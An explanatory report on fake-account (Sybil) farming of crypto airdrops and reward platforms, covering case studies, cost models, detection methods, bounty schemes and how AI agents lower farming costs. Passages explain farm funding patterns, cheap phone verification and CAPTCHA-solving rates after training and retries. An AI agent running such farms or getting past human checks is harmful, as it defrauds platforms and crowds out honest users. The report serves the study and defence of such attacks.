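# Fake accounts run by AI agents on platforms that pay rewards: how well proof of personhood, stake and reputation hold up

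## What is a Sybil attack, and why does paying rewards invite one?

In a Sybil attack, one operator, a person or a group, poses as many independent participants to gain more rewards or influence. Each false participant is a Sybil account. An operator can gain from the attack wherever a system hands out money, votes or matching funds per account. The attack is especially easy on blockchain platforms, because anyone can open an account there without giving a name.

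On 27 February 2026 the Fabric Foundation, which is building a network layer for robotics, launched a token called ROBO. It set aside 5% of the supply for an airdrop, a free distribution of tokens to accounts that meet activity criteria. Projects often announce these criteria only after the activity has taken place. In *We Found Some Next Level Clusters*, the analytics firm Bubblemaps traced some 7,500 accounts that were first funded about two months before the launch. The money came in similar amounts from seven exchanges and passed through three layers of new accounts before the tokens were claimed. Together the accounts took 199 million tokens, 40% of the airdrop. These were worth $8 million at launch, or a little over $1,000 per account.

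Bubblemaps inferred a single operator from the near-identical amounts, activity and timing. It did not name the operator and found no evidence against Fabric's core team. According to CryptoRank's *Coinbase-backed Fabric fights back*, a team member said the project had used location checks, a limit of one device per participant, and screening of wallets and activity. These measures reportedly reduced the farming (activity done only to qualify for rewards, usually across many accounts), but they did not stop it.

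### Addresses, tokens and airdrops

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. An account on it is an address, which software derives from a private key, a long random number that the holder uses to sign transactions. No central authority issues keys, and Rickard generated about 120,000 per second on a laptop in *Sybil Attacks on Airdrops*, so new addresses are effectively free. A wallet is the software that stores the keys, and one wallet can manage thousands of addresses, though press reports often use "wallet" to mean an address.

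Tokens are units recorded on the ledger that people can usually trade. Moving them costs a transaction fee in the chain's own currency (ether, or ETH, on the Ethereum blockchain), so a new address is of little use until somebody sends it some of that currency. That first payment stays on the public record, and it helped expose the ROBO accounts.

In a common form of airdrop, a program on the ledger holds a list of addresses and the amount of tokens due to each. A recipient sends a claim, pays the network fee and receives the tokens. TON's *Token airdrop* documents this process for one blockchain. The list doesn't identify the people who control the addresses. CoinDesk's *Connext Airdrop Marred by $38K Sybil Bot Attack* (2023) reports that a single wallet created four hours earlier gathered more than 200 claims through other wallets, even though the Connext network had limited its 2023 airdrop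 to one claim per wallet.

Projects run airdrops anyway because they want users. *Airdrops* (2023) describes the aim as a loyal community that keeps generating genuine economic activity after the giveaway. According to Armani (2025), in *Dune Digest 037*, some 76,000 wallets claimed tokens of the Monad blockchain in November 2025, worth $83.3 million at the earlier sale price. That averages about $1,100 per wallet. Nearly 59% of the wallets sold everything they received. Selling does not prove farming, since honest recipients may also want cash, but it suggests that many recipients did not become the loyal users that airdrops are meant to attract.

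A points programme works more slowly. The platform credits points for activity, and users hope to exchange them later for tokens, which the platform may never issue. Onchain Diary's *Delayed TGE* reports that the company KAST cancelled its planned token on 2 November 2026 and turned users' points into non-tradable units with no guaranteed value.

An operator may also use fake accounts to seek extra votes. A DAO is an organisation whose token holders control its treasury and rules by voting on a blockchain. An operator who could multiply votes in a DAO might decide how its treasury is spent, and the treasury can be worth far more than any single airdrop. Some funding programmes also match donations partly according to the number of donors, so adding fake donors can bring in more matching money.

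### Douceur's result

John Douceur of Microsoft Research introduced the term in his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. According to DL News, the name comes from *Sybil*, a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personality disorder. Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, which keep copies of a file on several strangers' machines so that no one bad machine can destroy it. If three of those machines are one machine under three names, that machine can destroy all three copies.

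Douceur distinguished entities, the real parties, from identities, the names under which they appear. A system can observe only the identities. It can determine which ones belong to different entities by relying on a trusted authority, its own tests, or identities it has already accepted. Douceur examined how well a system can do this without the authority.

A system that tests identities itself has to demand something that one party could not do alone, such as solving many computing puzzles within a time limit. But each puzzle has to be light enough for the weakest honest machine. Douceur's first lemma follows from this: a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can present ρ identities, rounded down. Someone with fifty times the computing power can therefore pass as fifty participants. This limit holds only if everybody takes the test at the same time. Otherwise the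 attacker can solve the puzzles one after another, each under a new name, and create any number of identities. Storage is a partial exception, because the system can keep asking for proof that the data is still there, though the test then ties up most of the space that honest participants wanted to use.

Vouching does not solve the problem. If a system admits anyone vouched for by *q* accepted identities, an attacker who gets *q* false identities through the tests can use them to admit as many more as desired. If honest participants test newcomers at different times, even a very weak attacker can gain multiple identities by presenting a different name to each group of *q* testers. With 1,000 honest testers and *q* = 10, the attacker can get 100 identities.

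Without a trusted authority or a scarce resource, a system cannot limit how many identities one party holds. A scarce resource limits that number only in proportion to how much of the resource the party owns. Douceur thought the conditions for doing better were unrealistic at any large scale: participants with nearly equal resources, simultaneous checks across the whole system, and more participants vouching for each identity than there are cheats. Some systems rely on an authority without their designers realizing it. For example, a network that identifies machines by their internet addresses often relies in this way on whoever allocates those addresses.

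*ZAPs* (2026), a paper on rewards in decentralised finance, restates Douceur's result in economic terms, saying that designers of an open system with no outside anchor for identity can only make Sybil attacks expensive, not prevent them. This goes a little beyond Douceur's lemmas, which concern what is possible and don't address cost, but cost is what matters for a platform that pays rewards.

### Bots, agents, Sybil accounts and collusion

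"Bot" and "agent" describe software, while "Sybil account" and "collusion" describe who is behind the accounts. People often use these terms interchangeably, which leads platforms to ban the wrong thing.

A bot is a program that operates an account by fixed rules. An agent is AI software that plans and carries out tasks online with little human supervision. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Australian government commissioned, describes agents built on a large language model, with surrounding software that runs a loop in which the agent plans a step, takes it, observes the outcome and plans again. According to the study, rule-based programs can run in such loops too. The newer agents differ because they are general-purpose, so they may find another route when a page changes in a way that the author of a fixed script did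 not foresee.

Neither kind of software makes an account fraudulent. Someone may let an agent use a platform and claim an airdrop through a single account. Even if the agent does everything, this is not an attack, because one person receives one reward.

A Sybil attack does not need an AI agent. A federal indictment of February 2026 accuses two Connecticut men of using thousands of people's personal data, bought on darknet markets and Telegram, to open gambling accounts and collect new-user bonuses. Prosecutors say one of them tracked the victims in a spreadsheet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Connecticut Men Charged In Alleged $3m Gambling Fraud Scheme*. In an older case, a Californian used an ordinary program to open more than 58,000 brokerage accounts and collect the tiny deposits that brokers send to test a new link to a bank account. Channel Daily News reported that the Californian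 was sentenced to 15 months in prison.

The number of agents on a platform says little about the number of people behind them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals (the people on whose authority agents act) behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents each. Reid and colleagues treat the figure as some evidence of identity fabrication. Alone, it seems fairly weak evidence, because running 88 agents is deceptive only if they are counted as 88 independent voices. But the agent count is clearly useless for measuring how many people take part, and it is hard to see how to fix it, because, as *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out, an operator can duplicate an agent's capabilities at almost no cost, and an agent has no body to tie it to.

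Collusion is when several real people, each with their own account, coordinate to take more than the rules intend. Proving that every account has a different owner does not stop it. Collusion is hard to distinguish from a Sybil attack when an operator pays verified people for the use of their accounts. Porobov (2026), in *The Price of Forgery*, observes that this looks equally like one attacker with many identities and like many users colluding. The sensible test is who controls the accounts. If the payer decides what the accounts do and collects what they earn, they are Sybil accounts, even if other people passed the identity checks.

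### The farmer's profit

Economists have a formal condition for a rule that gives nobody a reason to invent identities. As *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) puts it, a participant's payoff with extra identities must be no better than with one. A flat reward per account fails this condition as soon as an extra account earns more than it costs. The farmer's profit is

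*n*(*R* − *c*) − *F*

where *n* is the number of accounts, *R* the reward that each collects, *c* the cost of each account (fees, labour, whatever the platform's checks require) and *F* the fixed cost of setting up, such as writing the software.

A farmer might spend $2,000 on setup and $5 on each of 1,000 accounts. If the reward is $20 per account, the farmer makes a profit of 1,000 × ($20 − $5) − $2,000 = $13,000. If the reward is $6, the farmer loses $1,000. For a farm of this size, the break-even reward is $7, which covers the $5 cost of an account and its $2 share of the setup.

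A $6 reward is still not safe. Each account earns a dollar before the $2,000 setup cost, so 2,000 accounts break even and 10,000 make $8,000. Fixed costs therefore deter only small farms. *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms* (Javarone, Leonardos and Ventre, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in a more general model. When the issuer judges each account separately, profit rises in a straight line with the number of accounts, and a profitable attack has no natural limit.

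Actual rewards have often been far above $6. In 2023 one attacker funded more than 1,000 accounts, many of which qualified for the Arbitrum network's airdrop, and received tokens worth about $531,000, DL News reported, citing an analysis by LlamaRisk. That is around $500 per account funded, far more than the costs in the worked example. A farmer can only guess *R* when starting work, because the project may change its criteria or, like KAST, cancel the token, so the farmer has to discount the expected reward for that risk.

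The platform could pay less, but only up to a point. Honest users have costs too, and Javarone and colleagues assume, plausibly, that doing the intended task costs more than faking it. Unless each additional identity is expensive, a reward low enough to deter people running fake accounts will deter honest users first.

Catching accounts in groups cuts a farm's expected profit more. Javarone and colleagues assume that shared devices, funding or behaviour link a farmer's accounts, so if one is detected, the farmer loses the rewards from all of them. Suppose, in the $20 example, that each account independently runs a 0.1% risk of detection. A farm of 1,000 accounts then has only about a 37% chance of escaping detection, and its expected profit falls from $13,000 to about $350. The farmer would do better with around 560 accounts, for an expected profit of about $1,600. Linked detection therefore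 limits how large a farm is worth running, but a modest farm still makes money. To deter modest farms too, Javarone and colleagues add a penalty to the model, such as seizing a deposit.

### What each defence makes scarce

Keys cost nothing, so a defence has to tie the reward to something an operator cannot copy as easily. Porobov calls the resulting barrier the price of forgery, the lowest price at which an attacker can profitably obtain an account that a given check accepts.

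Screening transaction records makes fake accounts harder to run because each one needs a history that doesn't look suspicious. Analysts look for accounts with common funding or matching behaviour and exclude them. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) warns that funding links are weaker evidence when the money passes through centralised exchanges, as it did in the ROBO case, and proposes comparing the behaviour of pairs of accounts instead. An operator with enough patience can also manufacture a convincing history, and agents may make that easier.

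Proof of personhood is a check that an account belongs to a human who holds no other account in the system. If the check works, the operator needs another person for every account, which makes fake accounts harder to create. Douceur had already noted that methods for establishing human identity online generally depend on some direct interaction in the physical world. If one organisation runs the check, everyone else has to trust it, so the system again depends on a central authority of the kind Douceur described.

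Stake-weighted voting bases influence on the number of tokens a voter holds or locks, so a voter gains nothing by splitting 10,000 tokens across a thousand accounts. This applies Douceur's first lemma as policy, accepting influence in proportion to resources instead of trying to count people. That may suit a vote over a treasury, but it doesn't help a platform that wants to give every person the same reward.

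Reputation systems try to make trust scarce by scoring participants on past behaviour, ratings or payments. A simple average of ratings fails because Sybil accounts can rate one another highly. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) instead represents reputation as limited capacity on the links between participants. A payment goes through only along a chain of links with enough remaining capacity, and it uses up that capacity. In this design, honest users' exposure cannot exceed the capacity they have extended to the attacker's side, and it stayed bounded in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. The attacker still has to win an honest user's trust, which creating more accounts does not make easier.

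## How is airdrop farming done, and how well is it detected?

To collect the same airdrop many times, an operator has to fund every account with money for fees, use each one for whatever activity the project may reward, and gather the proceeds at the end. The ledger records each of these steps. Screening relies on these records looking different when one operator runs a thousand accounts in the cheapest way than when a thousand people act separately.

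### What a farm looks like on the ledger

*Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (Liu and Zhu, 2022) describes the basic patterns of airdrop farming, drawn from the airdrop of Hop Protocol, a bridge (a service that moves tokens between blockchains). Hop gave away 8% of its token supply. To qualify, an address needed at least two transfers and a total volume of $1,000.

In a star, the operator pays every account directly from one treasury account. In a chain, the treasury pays only the first account, which makes its qualifying transfers and passes the remaining money to the second, and so on. A chain ties up less money because the same $1,000 can qualify one account after another. Operators also combine the two, for example by having each account in a chain fund its own star. They usually send leftover money back to the treasury, though some leave it in the accounts to make them look ordinary.

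One star on the Optimism network shows how regular this can be. Most of its accounts moved about one token from the Polygon network to Optimism twice, then moved about one token back twice. The central account made similar transfers of about two tokens each.

Liu and Zhu also compared the order of accounts' activities. They turned each account's activities into a set of ordered pairs, each made up of an earlier activity and a later one. They then divided the number of pairs that two accounts share by the number that appear in either. Suppose one account deposits, swaps and withdraws, which gives three pairs. A second account does the same but lends something between the swap and the withdrawal, which gives six pairs, including the original three. Their similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. One random extra step therefore lowers the score without hiding the common order. A clustering algorithm then grouped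 accounts with similar sequences, and a second search looked for stars and chains inside each group.

Liu and Zhu wanted evidence from both behavior and transfer patterns because either can mislead. People who follow the same online tutorial do the same things in the same order. A large exchange pays out withdrawals from one wallet, so the transfers to its honest customers form a perfect star. Liu and Zhu removed the exchange addresses they knew about. They had no verified list of operators to test against, so their case studies show what farms look like but not how many the method would miss.

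Luo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms*, counted these patterns in farms that other users had reported. The reports covered 150 groups with 3,551 addresses from Hop, and 198 groups with 7,681 addresses from LayerZero, a protocol for passing messages between blockchains. In 83 of the Hop groups, one address had funded more than 80% of the others. One address had received money from more than 80% of the others in only 46. This difference makes sense because an operator has to fund the addresses but can postpone or skip collecting the money.

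To find chains of transfers, Luo and colleagues looked for transfers between blockchains that occurred within 30 minutes of each other and differed in value by no more than 1%. In 74 of the 150 Hop groups and 161 of the 198 LayerZero groups, more than half of the addresses took part in such transfers. The LayerZero figure is approximate because the data do not identify the final recipients. Activity at Hop rose sharply in December 2021 and January 2022, when the press was reporting rumours of upcoming airdrops.

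These percentages cover only farms that people caught and reported. Those people look for shared funders and matching transfers, so the percentages don't measure how common these patterns are among unreported farms.

Luo and colleagues also estimated what the Hop groups would have earned if Hop had not disqualified them. The base reward was about 330 tokens at $0.13 each, or some $44. Hop multiplied this by up to three for volume and by a further factor for early use. After fees, 104 of the 150 groups (69.3%) would have made a profit, usually less than $10,000 per group, and the rest would have lost money. The estimate leaves out labour and software costs.

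The disqualified addresses kept any reward they had earned for supplying tokens to the bridge. Hop based this reward on how much an address supplied and for how long. It did not screen for Sybil accounts when paying it, because splitting a deposit across many accounts earns nothing extra.

### How many recipients are Sybil accounts?

Hop's team flagged nearly a quarter of the addresses that had initially qualified for its airdrop, then invited the public to look for more. The team drew a graph of all transactions and removed small groups of addresses with no connection to the rest. This rule might also have removed a few friends who had dealt only with one another.

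Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, used a more elaborate method for its 2023 airdrop. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Sybil account*, the organisers graphed every transaction on the network and looked for large, densely connected groups. The published method, *Sybil detection*, adds that they split large groups using the Louvain algorithm, which finds sets of addresses with more links to each other than expected by chance. They then looked for transfers within clusters of more than 20 addresses, common sources of funds and similar activity.

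The foundation said it merged the accounts in each cluster into a single recipient, but The Block reported that the clusters were not eligible at all. If the foundation is right, an operator whose farm failed still received one reward, like anybody else, and lost only the fees, which is a mild deterrent. The $531,000 farm described earlier also got through the screening.

Nansen, the analytics firm that supplied the data for the Arbitrum airdrop, reports in *An on-chain distribution model for the Arbitrum community* that 625,143 addresses were eligible, about 28% of those that had moved funds to the network. Addresses could be excluded for earning fewer than three activity points as well as for suspected Sybil activity, so the other 72% can't be taken as the share of Sybils. The Block reported that more than a million wallets did all their trading within two days. That is suspicious, but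 someone who tried the network once and left would show the same pattern, so this count doesn't measure Sybils either.

The share of addresses suspected of being fake depends on the criteria. Almost six million addresses had used LayerZero's protocol. Its team first identified more than two million as suspect, then refined the criteria to protect legitimate users, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero Labs identifies 800,000 potential Sybil addresses in public list*. This change cut the suspected share from about a third to about 13%. The crypto news outlet Unchained later put the total at over a million fraudulent accounts, in its notes to an interview with LayerZero's chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino. Pellegrino stated in The Block's *LayerZero's ZRO token faces mixed reactions as Sybil crackdown continues* (2024) that 1.28 million addresses qualified in the end. Many of the remaining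 4.7 million may have used the protocol too little to qualify.

The number of false participants also depends on the definition of Sybil activity. The company's announcement, *Addressing Sybil Activity* (Mitch, 2024), listed operators with tens, hundreds or thousands of addresses, but also anyone who sent $0.01 back and forth just to have used a blockchain. People in the second group are farmers, but they are Sybil attackers only if they do this from several accounts, so a count that includes them overstates the number of false participants.

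zkSync and Linea combined detection with other safeguards. ZK Nation's *ZK Token FAQs* describes seven eligibility criteria for zkSync users. Unchained adds that the size of the reward also depended on the average balance an address had held over a year, and that the team used explicit Sybil detection as well. To the extent that rewards follow balances, splitting money among accounts gains little, as with Hop's deposits. Linea first asked users to pass an identity check. Polk, in *Linea Airdrop Sybil Detection*, still had 1,297,203 eligible addresses to screen after that, so the organisers evidently did not think the identity check was enough.

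The 2026 figures come from outsiders. Bubblemaps' figure for ROBO is a share of tokens and covers only the farm it traced. The scoring system in *ZAPs* rated 24% of the 31,717 wallets in its reference population as "likely bot" and another 44% as "suspicious". These ratings come from a formula and aren't based on confirmed cases, and a bot is not necessarily a Sybil account.

| Airdrop | Flagged | Compared with | Share | Basis |
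|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hop, 2022 (Liu and Zhu) | 10,253 addresses | 43,058 initially eligible | 24% | Small isolated groups in the transaction graph |
| LayerZero, 2024 (The Defiant) | about 800,000 addresses | almost 6 million that had used the protocol | 13% | The team's preliminary list, after it refined its criteria |
| ROBO, 2026 (Bubblemaps) | about 7,500 accounts | all tokens in the airdrop | 40% of tokens | One cluster, traced through funding and timing |

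The three shares have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the airdrops. Estimates from analytics firms' private models don't provide a reliable comparison either, because nobody outside the firms can check them.

### From an address's neighbourhood to a verdict

Cluster-hunting takes a lot of manual work because analysts have to choose thresholds and inspect groups for every new airdrop. In *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to automate it by training a classifier on past cases. Three of the researchers work in the risk department of the exchange Binance, and the data came from an airdrop connected with Binance's own identity token.

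1. For an address A, it collects two layers of transactions in each direction: the addresses that paid A and those that paid them, and the addresses that A paid and those that they paid in turn.
2. It calculates features for the addresses in these layers. Some concern amounts, such as balances and sums sent or received. Others concern the network, such as how many addresses each one deals with.
3. It combines these features at A. If A pays B, and B pays D and E, the method pools the amounts that all four send and calculates the minimum, maximum, mean, median and variance. It adds up the numbers of links.
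4. It takes the time features from A alone: when A first received money for fees, first made a transaction, first took part in the airdrop activity and last made a transaction, and the intervals between these events.
5. This gives 75 numbers, of which 7 concern time, 60 amounts and 8 the network. LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, turns them into a score. Addresses above a cut-off count as Sybil accounts.

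The method does not compare A directly with other accounts that the same treasury funded. But accounts funded on the same day with similar sums will have similar numbers, so the method will tend to classify them the same way.

Of the 193,701 addresses in the dataset, 23,240 (12%) were labelled as Sybil accounts. The method had a precision of 0.943 (the share of flagged addresses that were labelled Sybil) and a recall of 0.918 (the share of labelled Sybil addresses that it flagged). LightGBM with simpler features and no neighbourhood information had a precision of 0.782 and a recall of 0.715. A clustering method from the analytics company Trusta had a precision of 0.796 and a recall of 0.816.

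These results are probably too good. Liu and colleagues identified suspects by manual analysis and clustering, took back their rewards, and let them appeal. They labelled an account as a confirmed Sybil if its owner did not appeal or the appeal failed. A classifier trained and tested on such labels scores higher when it agrees with the earlier detection, even where that detection was wrong. If the clustering missed a farm, its accounts are labelled honest, and a better classifier that caught them would score lower. The comparison with Trusta's method is also a little unfair, because that method had no such labels to train on.

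Other choices may have made the task easier. Liu and colleagues removed addresses that had been active for more than a year, 2.6% of the data, including any farm accounts that an operator had kept active that long. They do not describe how they separated training data from test data. If accounts from one farm ended up in both, the classifier could recognise that farm instead of detecting new ones. The most useful features included the dates on which an address first received money for fees, made a transaction and joined the activity. These dates can show when known farms were busy, but that won't help detect farms in the next airdrop. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model depends on features of its dataset and doesn't transfer directly to others.

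How much the labels inflate the scores is impossible to say without confirmed cases from some other source. A second experiment at least gives an idea of how performance drops in a harder setting. In *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum*, Michał Bartnicki and Jarosław Chudziak tried to detect farms without using funding links at all. They wrote each wallet's history as a string of symbols for the time between transactions, the functions used and the structure of each transaction. They then compressed the strings with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, and calculated

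NCD(*x*, *y*) = [*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

where *C* is the compressed length and *xy* is the two histories joined together. If two histories compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 550 together, the distance is (550 − 400)/500 = 0.3, which suggests that they share a lot. If they take 900 bytes together, they share nothing and the distance is 1.

Bartnicki and Chudziak worried that accuracy could also be inflated if a classifier recognised a group by one program that hardly anyone else uses. They removed transactions involving such programs, about a quarter of the total, and accuracy barely changed. When they sorted wallets into Sybil accounts, ordinary users and trading bots, the compression method was right about 70% of the time and the best trained classifier about 80%. With equal numbers in each group, guessing would be right a third of the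 time. These scores aren't directly comparable with Binance's. The Sybil and honest labels also came from Hop's own list, so the problem of inherited labels remains.

In the same experiment, about 75% of the ten wallets most similar to a Sybil account were also Sybil accounts. Bartnicki and Chudziak also report a "top-10 recall" of 0.922, which they explain as the share of Sybil accounts with at least one other among their ten nearest neighbours. This is weaker evidence than the 75% figure, because ten wallets drawn at random from this sample would include a Sybil account about 98% of the time.

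Farms also change over time. When Bartnicki and Chudziak used wallets' later activity to search earlier activity, accuracy fell from 0.693 to 0.619 and top-10 recall from 0.933 to 0.782. The earlier and later activity came from the same airdrop, so performance might drop further on a new one.

They also disguised Sybil histories by adding ordinary-looking transactions, shifting the timing and swapping the order. At the highest level of disguise, the compression method found 98% of them, against 82% for the trained classifier. I'm wary of this result because both methods scored 100% on undisguised histories, far above their accuracy elsewhere.

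### What a small error rate does to a large airdrop

Suppose 1,000,000 addresses apply for an airdrop and 100,000 of them are Sybil accounts. A detector with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would flag 90,000 of the Sybil accounts and 18,000 of the 900,000 honest addresses. One in six flagged addresses would be honest, and 10,000 Sybil accounts would still collect the airdrop.

The outcome depends heavily on how common Sybil accounts are:

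| Sybil share of applicants | Sybil accounts flagged | Honest addresses flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 69% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 17% |
| 30% | 270,000 | 14,000 | 5% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. If a project deters most farmers and keeps using the same detector, most of the people it punishes will be honest.

If the published precision and recall hold for the whole dataset, the Binance results imply that some 1,300 honest addresses were wrongly flagged, a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. About 6% of the flagged addresses would then be honest. If only 2% of applicants were Sybil accounts, the same error rates would mean that about 29% of flagged addresses were honest.

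Some honest users are much more likely than others to be wrongly flagged as Sybils. Someone who withdraws from a popular exchange and follows a popular tutorial may have the same transaction pattern as thousands of strangers. One wrong flag can exclude that person from several airdrops. Liu and Zhu objected that later projects had disqualified addresses simply because they were on Hop's list, and the Arbitrum Foundation acknowledges that Hop helped compile the foundation's list of known Sybil entities.

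### Disclosure offers, bounties and appeals

Projects have asked people, including the farmers themselves, for information that isn't on the ledger. In 2022 Optimism had simply disqualified more than 17,000 suspected wallets, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero tells Sybil farmers to out themselves or face airdrop exclusion*. In May 2024 LayerZero instead offered farmers a deal, announced by Mitch. Operators who reported their own addresses within 14 days would keep 15% of their intended allocation. Operators the company identified later would get nothing, and anyone who then reported a farm would receive 10% of the farm's intended allocation.

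In the model of Luo and colleagues, a farmer who cares only about money accepts such an offer if the chance of detection is at least one minus the share on offer. For a 15% share, the chance must be at least 85%. Luo and colleagues also assume that each disclosure makes the remaining farmers easier to find, so early disclosures may prompt others. Their formula for the best offer is less useful than this decision rule, because it implies that an organiser who cares more about catching farms should offer less, which seems backwards.

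Owners of more than 100,000 addresses came forward, according to ForkLog's *LayerZero Labs Halts Public Hunt for Sybil Attackers* (2024). That is a good result for an offer that required little investigative work from the company. But an operator could disclose only the accounts most likely to be caught, so the disclosures probably cover the clumsier farms. They could still be valuable as training data, since the labels come from account holders rather than an earlier detector. A few labels may be wrong, because an honest user who feared a false accusation might also have accepted 15%.

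The bounty was less orderly. LayerZero received more than 3,000 reports and 30,000 appeals within hours, and Pellegrino paused the programme. Each report had to cover at least 20 addresses and explain its method, according to Coinspeaker's *LayerZero to Begin Reward Distribution for Sybil Bounty Hunters*. LayerZero's *Sybil report* also barred reports on addresses the company had already listed, so it paid only for new information.

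Some of the accused asked GitHub, which hosted the reports, to remove their accusers' accounts for knowingly making false claims. ForkLog reported that some accusers then registered new accounts and published new lists. The bounty had the same weakness as the airdrop because it offered rewards to people who could open as many accounts as they liked.

Pellegrino proposed that reporters put down a bond of 0.02 ETH, then worth about $60. Suppose a report names 20 accounts, each due to receive $200, and the bounty is $400. If the reporter loses the bond when the report fails, reporting is profitable on average whenever the chance of success is above 13%. The bond would deter random accusations, but many weak ones would still be worth making. It would be less of a deterrent for reports on large farms, where the bounty is bigger. LayerZero eventually published a list of successful bounty hunters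 and scheduled payment for 25 July.

Hop's earlier hunt was much smaller. The 150 validated reports that Luo and colleagues collected covered 3,551 addresses, while Hop's own team had found 10,253. Public hunters can add to a team's work, but LayerZero's 20-address requirement, like the cluster size in Arbitrum's method, largely excluded small farms.

Appeals correct some mistakes, but reviewing them takes time. In the example with 108,000 flagged addresses, reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 18,000 hours. If half of the 18,000 honest users appealed successfully and no operator did, one in eleven of the remaining exclusions would still be wrong. Operators can appeal too, and they have more accounts at stake. An honest user who stands to lose $50 may never notice the decision or may not think an appeal worth the trouble. Binance's practice of counting silence as confirmation is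 therefore hard to defend.

All of these procedures need time, and they work best before the operator has sold the tokens. A project can gain time through vesting, which means releasing tokens only after a waiting period, though honest recipients then have to wait too. The linked detection that Javarone and colleagues modelled depends on vesting, because the project can cancel a farm's rewards only while it still holds them.

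## What changes when software agents do the farming?

An ordinary script already keeps the cost of each account, the *c* in the farmer's profit, fairly low, because it can create addresses, send transactions and repeat the same steps a thousand times. It tends to fail when a web page changes, when a site asks for proof that the visitor is human, or when a reward depends on posts that have to make sense. An agent can often carry on in these situations, so it greatly reduces some parts of *c* but leaves others unchanged.

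### Which costs fall

Opening a blockchain address costs almost nothing, with or without an agent. Joining a social platform usually requires a phone number that can receive a verification code by text. Operators buy these codes from vendors that run large banks of SIM cards. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a code cost an average of $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia in the year to July 2025. It cost $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan because of SIM card prices and photo ID rules. Prices vary by platform too, from $0.08 for Shopify and $0.10 for X to $1.02 for WhatsApp. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the index behind these figures, which covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

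When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time, and codes from another worked more than 90% of the time. At the average US price, and without refunds, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first vendor and at most $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Platforms have learned to recognise cheap virtual numbers, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's. Agents can't help here because somebody still has to buy the card and keep it in a device. Governments can also push the price up. The UK passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and vendors stopped offering Russian numbers after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others.

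Agents probably save farmers the most money on producing believable activity. In a 2022 study cited by the Cambridge team, ten euros bought about 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments, so a comment cost about 450 times as much as a view. At least part of the difference must have been the cost of writing the comments, which a language model now does for very little.

Simple fake engagement was already cheap. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* describes a test that NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence ran on seven platforms in autumn 2025. For about €252, the centre bought more than 100,000 likes, views and other reactions from over 30,000 fake accounts. Four weeks later, most of the accounts were still active on most platforms, though the Russian network VKontakte had removed 96% of those on its site. That is less than a cent per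 account, but the money bought only brief use of accounts that somebody else owned. An operator who wants to collect rewards needs to control the accounts for longer.

The cost of supervision is harder to estimate. If an agent can still use a page after it changes, the operator spends less time repairing scripts. But the operator still has to choose what to farm and check the agents' work, and now also has to pay for the model's computing time. An agent with access to a wallet can also lose the money in it. It is still unclear how many accounts one person can run this way, and at what wage cost.

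Agents don't reduce the capital a farm needs. When an airdrop requires only a certain volume of transfers, as Hop's did, the same $1,000 can pass through one account after another. But if the reward depends on an account's average balance over a year, each account needs its own money. At 5% interest, leaving $1,000 in an account for a year costs $50, far more than a phone number costs.

| Part of the cost | Rough size | What agents change |
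|---|---|---|
| Registration | Almost nothing on a blockchain | Little, because scripts already do it |
| Phone number | $0.08 to $4.93 on average, depending on the country | Nothing |
| Test for humans | Cents or less if software can solve it | A lot, if the test is an online puzzle |
| Believable activity | About €0.05 per comment in 2022 | A lot |
| Supervision | Unknown | Some, though the operator still sets up and checks the agents |
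| Capital | $50 a year for $1,000 at 5% interest, plus network fees | Nothing |

### Tests that are supposed to stop software

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. In May 2025, CAPTCHAs still worked fairly well against agents. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested people and agents on 20 types of CAPTCHA. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and every agent did much worse. The most expensive model cost $94.60 to run and solved only 5%.

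By September 2026, training could make a small model far better at solving CAPTCHAs. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) generated 50,000 puzzles of 20 types and used some to train an open model with nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The model solved 11.4% of the test puzzles before training, 70.5% after studying worked examples, and 71.7% after a further round of trial and error. Three commercial models without this training scored between 49% and 69%, and people scored 94.1%.

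The untrained model's main problem was that it rarely pressed the submit button. It solved 56.6% of puzzles across the four types that submit automatically, but at most 0.5% of each of the other 16 types. Low scores for general-purpose agents may therefore be a poor measure of how secure a puzzle is, because a modest amount of training can fix this sort of mistake. The test puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles, so the trained model would probably do worse on a real site's own designs.

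Retries weaken the tests further. With five attempts at the same puzzle, the model that had only studied examples solved 86%. If a site serves a new puzzle after each failure, drawn at random from all 20 types, the chance of passing within five attempts is 1 − 0.295⁵, or about 99.8%. A site can limit retries, but people also fail about 6% of these puzzles.

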